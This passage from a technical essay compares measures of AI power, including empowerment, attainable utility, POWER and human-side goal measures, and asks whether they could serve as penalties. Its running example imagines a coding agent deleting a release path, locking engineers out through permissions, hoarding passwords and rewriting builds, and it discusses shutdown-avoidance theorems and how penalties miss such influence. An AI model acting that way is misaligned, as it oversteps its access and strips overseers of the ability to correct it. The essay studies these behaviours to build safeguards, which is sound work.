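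Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the coding agent restarts the same server every time, the engineer has no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is 0. Channel capacity gets rid of this dependence. A channel is a table of probabilities p(s | a), which gives the chance of each outcome s after each action a. Its capacity is

C = max I(A; S),

where the maximum runs over every possible mix of actions. Capacity therefore depends only on what the actions would do.

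### Empowerment in small cases

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what follows them. Klyubin and colleagues let the agent choose a sequence of n actions, written Aⁿ, and look at the state Sₙ at the end:

𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s),

where s is the current state. Three cases with a single action show how it behaves:

- Four actions lead with certainty to four distinct outcomes. The best mix uses each action equally often, so H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is 0. Empowerment is 2 bits.
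- Four actions all lead to the same outcome. There is never any uncertainty to remove, so empowerment is 0.
- A two-way choice goes wrong 10 percent of the time. With equal use, H(S) is 1 bit. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

If the two-way choice went wrong half the time, empowerment would be 0. If it always went wrong, empowerment would be back at 1 bit, because the agent could get either result by choosing the opposite.

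When nothing depends on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, a robot on an open grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put at each step. Three steps allow 5³ = 125 sequences, but many end on the same square. The robot can reach 25 squares, so its three-step empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. In a corner it can reach only 10, which gives 3.32 bits.

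These calculations fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what has happened so far, which suits a coding agent that reads test results before choosing its next command.

The original definition counts only the influence that an agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result. That definition makes sense for an organism choosing where to go, but it is a poor basis for a penalty, because an agent could lower its score by not looking at the results of its actions. A designer should therefore define outcomes by the state of the environment, as Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) do in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*.

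### Power that an agent holds and power that it uses

Empowerment describes what an agent could do at best. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, and not of the agent's policy. Song and colleagues use a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is the information that actions carry about future states under the policy the agent actually follows. They define it as

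𝓔(π) = E[I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)],

where π is the policy, aₜ is the action it takes in state sₜ, and s* is a state some random number of steps later. Each further step of delay is less likely by a factor of γ. The average E runs over the states that the agent visits, and nothing in the formula searches for a better mix of actions.

The difference matters most for an agent that has power but doesn't use it. Suppose an administrator password opens four company systems, and each of four actions changes a different one. Without the password, all four actions lead to the same login page.

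| Agent | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Has no password | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Has the password, always changes the test system | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Has the password, changes each of the other three systems 1 percent of the time | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Has the password, changes all four equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Has the password, always shuts down payroll | 2 bits | 0 bits |

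The last row shows that effective empowerment can also miss power that is being fully used. An agent that shuts down payroll every time is perfectly predictable, so an observer learns nothing new from its action. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that someone who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no information of this kind, however completely they succeed. If the goal varies and the observer doesn't know it, the same behaviour can carry information, but at most log₂ N bits for N possible goals.

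This explains why effective empowerment can still help judge ability. Song and colleagues built an estimator for language-model agents and gave the agents varying goals in a small grid game. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The grid and the legal moves were the same, so the agents had become less skilled at using the options the game offered.

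A power penalty should use empowerment, because empowerment rises as soon as the agent gets the password, before the agent uses it. A penalty on effective empowerment would not apply to an agent that kept the password but behaved predictably. The penalty would even fall if the agent replaced a varied routine with a single drastic action.

Empowerment, though, can miss whether an agent knows how to use its options. Suppose one of 10,000 four-digit codes opens a cabinet of backup drives and the others do nothing. A calculation that uses the true code gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment whether or not the agent knows the code, because typing the right digits is always among its possible actions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and others, points out a similar problem with POWER, the average optimal value an agent can attain over a distribution of goals. Some policy picks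 the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person buying a ticket has the power to win.

Salge and colleagues describe a version that handles this by averaging the channel over everything the agent doesn't know. Before the agent learns the code, each guess has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the cabinet, so the choice of code makes no difference and empowerment is 0. Once the agent has read the code in an old email, empowerment is 1 bit. To use this version, the designer must estimate what the agent knows as well as what its actions do.

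### The proposal to penalize empowerment

Most research on empowerment tries to increase it. An agent that does so will avoid walls and pick up keys without any other reward. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered the reverse, as Turner and colleagues note: an agent that minimizes its empowerment might have fewer side effects. The idea was to keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage, even if it had no intention of doing any. A cleaning robot, for instance, should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. In the simplest version, the agent would train on

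R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · 𝔈ₙ(s′).

Amodei and colleagues didn't think this would work as it stood, partly because bits measure how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much is at stake. Choosing whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses is worth at most 1 bit, as is choosing between two colours for a status icon.

Empowerment can also overstate an agent's power. If a log records everything the agent does, each action leads to a different state, and empowerment is at its maximum even if the actions have no other effect. Companies routinely keep such audit logs. With 1,000 possible commands, the log alone gives the coding agent log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of empowerment. A designer would have to leave the log out of the state, or the penalty would count close supervision as a source of power.

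They also worried about perverse incentives. An agent that can either break a vase or leave it intact loses that choice once it breaks the vase. Its empowerment then falls, so a penalty meant to prevent damage gives the agent a reason to cause it.

The company's release system has the same problem. Suppose both release paths work, and at each step the agent can delete one of them or do nothing. It can reach all four states of the system within two steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it deletes the manual path, it can reach only two states, and its empowerment drops to 1 bit. With λ = 0.1, this reduces the penalty by 0.1 points at every later step, or 2 points in total at γ = 0.95. An empowerment penalty therefore rewards a deletion that relative reachability penalizes.

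Part of the fault lies in penalizing the level of empowerment and not a change in it. A designer could borrow the no-op comparison from AUP and charge only for gains:

max(0, 𝔈ₙ(after the action) − 𝔈ₙ(after a no-op)).

Deleting the path would then leave the penalty unchanged, so the agent would have no reason to avoid deleting it. Penalizing any change would discourage the deletion with a 1-bit penalty, but it would also discourage the agent from giving up power it no longer needs. Neither repair solves the problem of the button and the million houses. Amodei and colleagues still found it encouraging that such a simple quantity could capture a very general notion of influence, and they left better variants to later research.

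### How much the encoding matters

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment in one sentence, calling it "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They meant that the score depends on how the designer divides an agent's behaviour into actions. They gave no example, and whether the objection holds depends on how the designer changes the encoding.

Adding duplicate actions does not change an agent's empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent takes every action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the unusual action is rare. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is 1 bit, the same as with two actions, because the mix that maximizes mutual information gives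 half its weight to the unusual action. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as one logical action, and the maximum in the formula does this automatically.

The objection therefore holds against a shortcut that replaces the best mix of actions with random ones. Jung and colleagues show how the error grows with the horizon. In a world with three states, the agent can always reach two distinct results from one of the states, so that state's empowerment stays at 1 bit. Under random actions, the mutual information falls from 1 bit at one step to about 0.19 bits at five, because a growing share of the possible action sequences ends in a trap.

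Turner and colleagues are right, however, about changing the size of an action. For example, if an agent can set all four switches on a panel with a single action, it can reach 16 settings in one step, which gives 4 bits. If it can flip at most one switch per action, it can reach five settings, which gives 2.32 bits. Yet an owner who cares only about the final setting would hardly call one agent much more powerful than the other.

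A longer horizon helps in this case. After four steps, both agents can reach all 16 settings, so both have 4 bits. A designer should therefore fix the horizon in hours or days, not in actions, so that a script and the separate commands inside it cover the same period. This problem also affects AUP, because its discount factor and one-step comparison depend on how long a step is.

The horizon is another arbitrary choice, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that no single value is reliable. Suppose a test server lets the agent load one of four configurations and then resets itself on the following step. After any odd number of steps, the agent controls which of four states the server is in, so the score is 2 bits. After any even number, it is 0. The score keeps alternating however long the horizon is. POWER avoids this because it adds up the discounted rewards from each step.

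Looking only at the final state causes a related error. Suppose the agent chooses one of two settings today and one of two tomorrow. It has more control if the two choices are independent than if today's choice determines tomorrow's. But tomorrow's state has two possible values either way, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. Turner and co-authors suggest measuring the information that actions carry about the whole sequence of states, which would give 2 bits for the independent choices and 1 bit for the linked ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment this way, with closed-loop actions.

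The description of outcomes can matter even more than the description of actions. Jung and colleagues work with continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, where any two actions usually lead to slightly different results. Without noise, every state where this happens would have the maximum empowerment. They add a little random noise to represent limited precision, so that outcomes too close to tell apart no longer count as separate. The amount of noise therefore affects how powerful the agent appears.

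### Outcomes that nobody cares about

A designer can also limit which parts of the future state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a sensor, a filter that selects the components an agent seeks to control. For the coding agent, a sensor might keep the list of working release paths and drop the wording of code comments. This would remove many worthless bits, but someone has to decide what to keep, and the measure would miss influence over anything the sensor leaves out, just as a resource penalty misses items that aren't on its list.

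Without such a filter, empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which empowerment is much higher when a person can't reach any of their goals. The person has three steps to reach one of four goals, and a robot can set the environment in one of two ways. In the first, the person can't reach any goal but controls seven switches unrelated to the goals. Flipping one switch or none at each step allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty. They can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which allows only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

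A penalty can therefore be larger for an agent with many trivial options than for one with a few important ones. Song and colleagues similarly found that, in a simulated retail service desk, smaller models scored higher on effective empowerment than larger ones because they made up many invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message. They also give the example of a salary negotiation, in which one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

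Goal-based measures can tell these cases apart. If an auxiliary goal pays 1 point for every house without electricity, access to the button that cuts off a million houses raises the attainable reward by up to a million points, while empowerment rises by at most 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make a related criticism: empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of the ability to attain goals. They measure a person's power as

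I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g if they pursue it, and ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, which matches empowerment in the simplest case.

The two measures differ when actions are unreliable. For the two-way choice that goes wrong 10 percent of the time, with one goal per outcome and ζ = 1, the goal-based measure is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that the goal-based measure is never lower than empowerment in one-step cases like this, provided the person acts rationally. With ζ = 2, the value they recommend, the goal-based measure is 0.70 bits.

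The gap affects which situations look powerful as well as the size of the numbers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was also a possible goal, so no option was worthless. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 means identical order. There is little reason to expect closer agreement in an office, where most distinguishable outcomes matter to nobody.

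## Deciding whose power to measure

A designer can compute empowerment or attainable utility for anyone who acts, such as the coding agent, its manager or an engineer in another team, and so has to choose whose power to measure. The designer could limit the agent's own power, protect the power of the people it serves or, most ambitiously, protect the power of everyone its actions affect.

Limiting the agent's own power requires the least knowledge. The designer needs to know the effects of the agent's actions and what baseline to compare them with, but not which parts of the environment are people. To protect the users, the designer also needs to know what they can do, what they might want and how they behave. To protect everyone, the designer must also identify the other people affected, who may never have agreed to deal with the agent, and decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's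 gain.

### Where the agent's power and other people's come apart

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent can do. The maximum in R(x; y) is taken over the agent's policies, and the Q-values in AUP describe what the agent could achieve. Other people appear only as part of the environment. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant example, no term in the penalty measures what the customer can do.

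Turner and colleagues still meant AUP to serve people, by keeping the agent able to attain the right goal until the designers correct its reward. But this helps only if the designers can still correct it, and AUP detects the designers' loss of that ability only when it changes what the agent itself can attain.

Suppose the coding agent changes the permissions on the manual release path so that only its own account can use it. The engineers can then no longer overrule the agent. But the agent can reach all four states of the release system as easily as before, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0. AUP also gives 0, unless the engineers would have used the path in a way that affected an auxiliary goal.

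How well limiting an agent's power protects other people depends on whether power is scarce, meaning that more for one party leaves less for the rest. The LessWrong post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. In common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, it is not scarce, at least by a partial definition. An office falls somewhere between these two cases. Limiting the agent's power makes sense if the agent acts like a rival, but it helps less if the agent acts like a careless colleague who takes options from others without gaining any.

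Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object to side-effect penalties on these grounds and propose counting other agents' prospects directly. When their agent finishes its task, it receives

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where r is its own reward for the last step and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a value function that someone else might have, giving the reward they can expect from that state, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

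One experiment uses a version of this reward for agents that act at the same time. Two agents each have to build a box in a workshop with a single key. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ close to zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Once α₂ exceeds about 0.011, the first agent returns the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. Returning it lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so a small α₂ is enough. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent waits for the other to finish, and the scores become −33 and −25.

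The method needs a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain one. They point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes them hard to add up.

### When helping one person weakens another

Protecting only the user can disempower other people, though it might spare a designer most of this work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, until the rest of the team struggles to meet at all. This can happen without the assistant intending it, or even representing the team as people with plans.

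They measure the harm through the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions carry about future states. Let J(π) be the sum of this quantity over an episode, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy π. Bystander disempowerment is then

D = J(reference policy) − J(learned policy),

where both policies run in the same environment with the same people. If D is positive, the assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference.

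Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. They define a trade-off as an action that, compared with the reference, raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. If the assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses add up to more than the bystander can gain in other ways, then the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the theorem assumes a limit on those other gains instead of deriving one. Still, it directs attention to the assistant's policy rather than the map, since a narrow corridor harms nobody unless an assistant learns to stand in it.

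They argue that measures of reachability can miss this kind of loss. Suppose an engineer decides each day which of four versions of a program goes live, and picks each equally often. If the agent carries out the decision, the engineer's choice carries 2 bits of information about what happens. If the agent instead ignores the engineer and puts the four versions live in turn, every version still goes live, so no state has become unreachable. But the engineer's choice no longer affects which version goes live, so it carries 0 bits.

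Yang and colleagues generated 400 gridworlds of 5 × 5 squares to see how often assistants disempower bystanders. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. Boxes and walls block some routes, and the assistant can move the boxes. In each world, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant's reward included the bystander. The table gives the share of worlds in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 worlds per row.

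| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference to the two weaker assistants but a great deal to the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant that uses it has less reason to freeze the bystander. Greater ability alone did not make the results steadily worse. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user and perhaps less need to obstruct anyone.

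These rates depend heavily on the reference policy, which was an assistant that acts at random. In one world, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. A random assistant would probably move the box sooner or later, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that does nothing, because that assistant would leave the box there too.

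The estimates are also cruder than the definition. Yang and colleagues vary the bystander's next move, simulate three steps in which everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random, and record where the bystander ends up. This detects a blocked corridor or a frozen bystander, but it would not detect an assistant that overrides whatever the bystander chooses, because the simulation replaces that assistant with a random one. The experiments show that assistants often leave bystanders in worse positions, but they don't test the subtler loss that the engineer suffers.

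The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in another 110 worlds, where people must pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 worlds and made no significant difference in the rest. It also increased the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them can take.

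### Counting the goals people can attain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure people's power in terms of goals instead of information. Their formula, which they also use in their 2026 paper, is I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g. A goal can be any set of states the person might want the world to be in. C(g) depends on what the person would do if they had that goal, what other people would do, and what the agent will do. The agent never has to guess which goal the person really has.

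Set the reliability exponent ζ to 2, as they recommend, and ignore discounting. An engineer who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has

log₂ (4 × 1²) = 2 bits.

If the engineer can still choose among the four goals but succeeds only half the time, the result is

log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

With ζ = 1 it would be 1 bit. Setting ζ to 2 therefore penalizes unreliability heavily, giving the second engineer the same score as someone who has no choice and faces a single certain outcome.

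Heitzig and Potham defend setting ζ = 2 by appealing to symmetry. If a person controls which of four outcomes happens, the score is 2 bits. If pure chance controls it, each outcome has a probability of 1/4 whatever the person does, and the score is log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. Only ζ = 2 puts the two cases at equal distances from zero. This symmetry is a reason to find the formula elegant, but weak evidence about how much reliability matters to people.

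The formula also counts a goal as attained no matter who brings it about. In the earlier example, the agent ignores the engineer and puts four versions live in turn. If the goals are for each version to go live at some point during the week, all four come true without the engineer, who still scores 2 bits. The 2025 paper avoids this by recommending a set of goals of which exactly one comes true in any course of events, such as one goal for each version that could be live on Friday evening. The engineer then correctly scores 0 bits. The 2026 definition requires only that every state belong to some goal, so a designer who uses it has to watch for goals that come true whatever the person does.

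### Weighing one person against another

Because C(g) always lies between 0 and 1, the measure avoids the problem of scale that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised. Nobody can dominate the total merely by having enormous rewards at stake. To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two engineers who have 2 bits each give P = −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is −log₂ (1/16 + 1) = −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. The full objective then combines P over time and over chance, and prefers futures in which people's power is steady and predictable.

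In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can't make up for it, but gains to several people together can. If one engineer loses their only choice while two colleagues each go from 1 bit to 3, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so P rises and the agent counts the change as an improvement.

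Under the 2026 paper's general rule, gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can never compensate for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting each person in a company of 100 against the other 99 therefore takes a ξ of about 6.65. At that value, someone with one bit less than a colleague counts a hundred times as much in the sum, so the agent attends to little except whoever has the least power. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that does this more directly by counting only the worst-off person. It protects minorities well, but it could stop the agent from making a change that helps 99 people and slightly inconveniences the one with the fewest options.

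Unequal weights can also shift the burden to a third party. In another example from *Be Considerate*, three agents are heading for an exit. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives the owner a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the remaining agent to take the long way round as well.

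### What human-side measures have to assume

The set of goals is easy to distort. If a designer lists "the release goes out this week" as the manager's one goal, and a release on each of five weekdays as separate goals for an engineer, the same decision can give the engineer up to 2.32 bits of power and the manager 0. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The result then depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world into states, and the measure again counts many outcomes that nobody cares about.

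Agreeing on what to count is hard even when the measure doesn't use a formula. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses a language model to score AI assistants against written criteria on 3,000 simulated user queries, and acknowledges that people differ widely on which behaviours support human agency.

The model of human behaviour matters just as much. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming that people sometimes follow habits and social norms, and otherwise tend to pick the better options, though not always. In the 2025 version, people also expect the agent to take the worst action that its promises allow. The paper says this assumption is not meant to be realistic. It gives the agent a reason to make binding promises, because people can plan around promises they can rely on. A designer who used the model to measure power would therefore be using one built partly to encourage such promises.

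Errors in the agent's model can favour the agent. If the model overstates how easily engineers could rebuild the manual release path, deleting it looks almost harmless. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach. The evidence for the approach is slight so far. Their 2025 experiment had one robot and one person in a small gridworld, where the robot had to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. The robot learned to do this in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment could not test the aversion to inequality because it included only one person.

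Another difficulty is that a goal an engineer can reach only with the agent's help counts towards the engineer's power for as long as the agent is expected to help. Engineers who have forgotten how to diagnose a failing test can therefore appear more powerful than before. To correct for this, Heitzig and Potham propose that the agent should plan as if there were a small chance, at every step, that it would stop working.

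This points to a deeper problem with relying on human-side measures alone. They estimate what people can attain given what the agent will do, and designers usually want a power penalty because they don't trust forecasts of the agent's behavior. An agent could collect every password in the company while helping everyone, and people's measured power might only rise. AUP would penalize the agent for each password as it acquired it, because AUP measures what the agent could do with the password, whatever the agent plans to do.

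On the other hand, only a human-side measure detects the change of permissions that locks the engineers out but leaves the agent's own options unchanged. For the coding agent, it makes sense to keep an agent-side penalty and also protect a few things that people must remain able to do, such as stopping a release, restoring an old version and revoking the agent's access. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure in a similar way, as a constraint on an agent that serves its user. With so few goals, the designer needs to model only a handful of people and actions, and can check the model by asking the engineers to stop a release while the agent is switched off. The drawback is that the designer is writing a list again, this time of people's abilities instead of the agent's resources.

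## Checking whether the measures register unlisted influence

The case for a general measure rests on instrumental convergence, which is also the main reason to expect displacement. If influence that helps an agent pursue its own goal would also help it pursue many others, then a measure of how well it could pursue those other goals will rise when it gains that influence. The designer doesn't have to know whether the influence will come from a password, a build process or a trusting colleague.

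Song and colleagues found a small instance of this with effective empowerment. They removed the automatic login from the administration panel of a test shopping site, so a language-model agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and type them in. Logging in earned no reward, and the estimator had no prior information that credentials matter. Typing valid credentials still scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 bits for invalid ones (the approximation they used can fall below zero). In another test, 40 percent of one model's runs left the test server for real websites, which raised its score. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because leaving did not help with the task, but a designer looking for unlisted access would want the score to rise.

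The argument can still fail if the influence is useless for the goals the designer chose, or if the agent's model of the world leaves out the route by which the influence works.

### POWER and the theorems about it

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* turns the idea of usefulness for many goals into a formula:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect under R when it starts in state s, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the sum over later steps into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

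One small graph from the paper shows how this works. The agent stands at a fork with three exits and can't come back once it has chosen:

- Off is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The left room has two states. The agent can stay in the lower one, but has to return from the upper one after a single step.
- The right room also has two states. The agent can stay in either or move between them.

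Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. In the left room, starting from the lower state, it can choose only at every other step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 at γ = 0.95.

These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, Off has the highest POWER. The paper addresses this by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. If a reward function makes the left room more valuable than the right, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right room more valuable. When the right room starts out more valuable, the swap doesn't always make the left room more valuable, because the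 right room has an option that the left room lacks. Across all permutations, the right room is therefore more valuable at least as often as the left.

Turner and co-authors prove this in general. If the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, where "most" means at least half of the permutations that make any difference. Under somewhat stricter conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. They also prove that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state that they can't leave. Shutdown is usually modelled as such a state. In the small graph, Off is the best exit for only about 24 percent of random reward functions.

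The results above concern optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli relax the optimality condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results require only that changing a decision rule's settings can change the outcome it picks. A rule that always chooses A doesn't qualify, but a rule that chooses A when a parameter is 1 and B when it is from 2 to 6 does, even though it optimizes nothing.

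POWER can also be higher after an action that is optimal for fewer goals. The 2019 paper gives a graph in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of the goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains on a few goals can outweigh small losses on many. A penalty on POWER could therefore be larger for the action that fewer agents would want to take.

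### Which objections matter for a penalty

Most criticism of these theorems concerns their use as predictions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems are about staying switched on and keeping options open. They fit an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales equally well, so the third claim needs a further argument.

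Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. An agent might choose between helping an old lady, mugging her, insulting her and murdering her. Most permutations of the true moral values favor something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent not to help. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. At best, the count suggests what designers might have produced by accident, but designers don't assign rewards at random.

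These are good objections to a forecast that agents will seek power, but they hardly affect the case for a power penalty's working. The penalty needs only the first of the three claims, that influence would help with the goals in the measure, and Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful. The objections do affect whether the penalty is worth having, because penalizing an agent with no inclination to seek power would prevent some useful work without improving safety.

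Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents would really do this, and the danger has an easy fix, or they would realize that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, and counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

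The second possibility is a problem for a penalty. With random rewards, a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99 if the agent can stay in any of them, compared with 0.67 for the right room. A penalty on POWER would then penalize access to Dreamland more than access to the real options in the right room, unless someone decides that the 99 states are alike. Appealing to permutations doesn't help, because a penalty has to be calculated from one particular distribution. Choosing that distribution is the same problem as choosing the auxiliary goals in AUP. Five random goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, but an office has many more distinctions that don't matter.

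Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid relying on a distribution over desires. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had argued that randomly chosen desires create only biases towards certain choices, and that even those biases depend on how one draws the desires. Clark replies that if a goal takes time to reach, people may revoke it first. An agent that regards its goal as settled therefore gains from making people less ready to intervene, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it identifies an incentive without predicting what the agent will do. A penalty also needs the size, since a tiny measured change deters nothing. But a designer can calculate the size for a particular agent and set of goals, while a forecaster has to guess the agent and the goals.

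### Influence that was already within reach

Another result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* limits what any measure of this kind can register. If an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the difference is at most 0.05, so an agent that can get something in one step has almost as much POWER as one that already has it.

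AUP has the same property, because the no-op's Q-value already includes whatever the agent could pick up one step later. That is why AUP's one-step version missed the off-switch. The database password raised the agent's value for migrating the database from 8 to 11, which is realistic only if doing nothing would make the agent lose the offer or wait a long time for another.

Suppose some form of influence is worth X to an auxiliary goal and takes K steps to obtain. Added up over those steps, and before scaling, AUP's one-step penalties come to

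γ · (1 − γᴷ) · X.

At γ = 0.95, this penalty is about 5 percent of X if the influence takes one step, 61 percent if it takes 20, and 94 percent if it takes 100. AUP therefore penalizes an agent for nearly the full value of influence it has to build slowly, but for very little of the value of influence it can take at any time. This is defensible as a description of power, since an agent that can take influence at any time was already powerful. But it is a weak deterrent, because that agent receives almost no penalty for the step that puts the influence to use.

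### The coding agent's five cases

The coding agent can gain influence without changing the company's three counters by rewriting the build process, starting a job that acts for it, changing the manager's beliefs, making engineers depend on it, or removing their options. A general measure may miss any of these because its definition excludes them, or because the agent's world model leaves out something such as what the manager believes. We can separate these causes by first assuming that the world model is perfect, so that any influence the measure still misses is due to a gap in its definition.

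The comparison uses the original form of relative reachability (which counts only losses), AUP with its one-step comparison, and a penalty on gains in the agent's empowerment. For the human side, it uses Heitzig and Potham's measure, which adds up the goals that each person could attain.

Only the agent's notes describe the new build process. Relative reachability gives no penalty as long as the agent could restore the old process, because the agent can still reach every state it could reach before. Empowerment rises because the agent can now stop a release by refusing to build it. Before the rewrite, an engineer would have stepped in and the release would have gone out anyway. The agent's choice now adds 1 bit of empowerment instead of 0.

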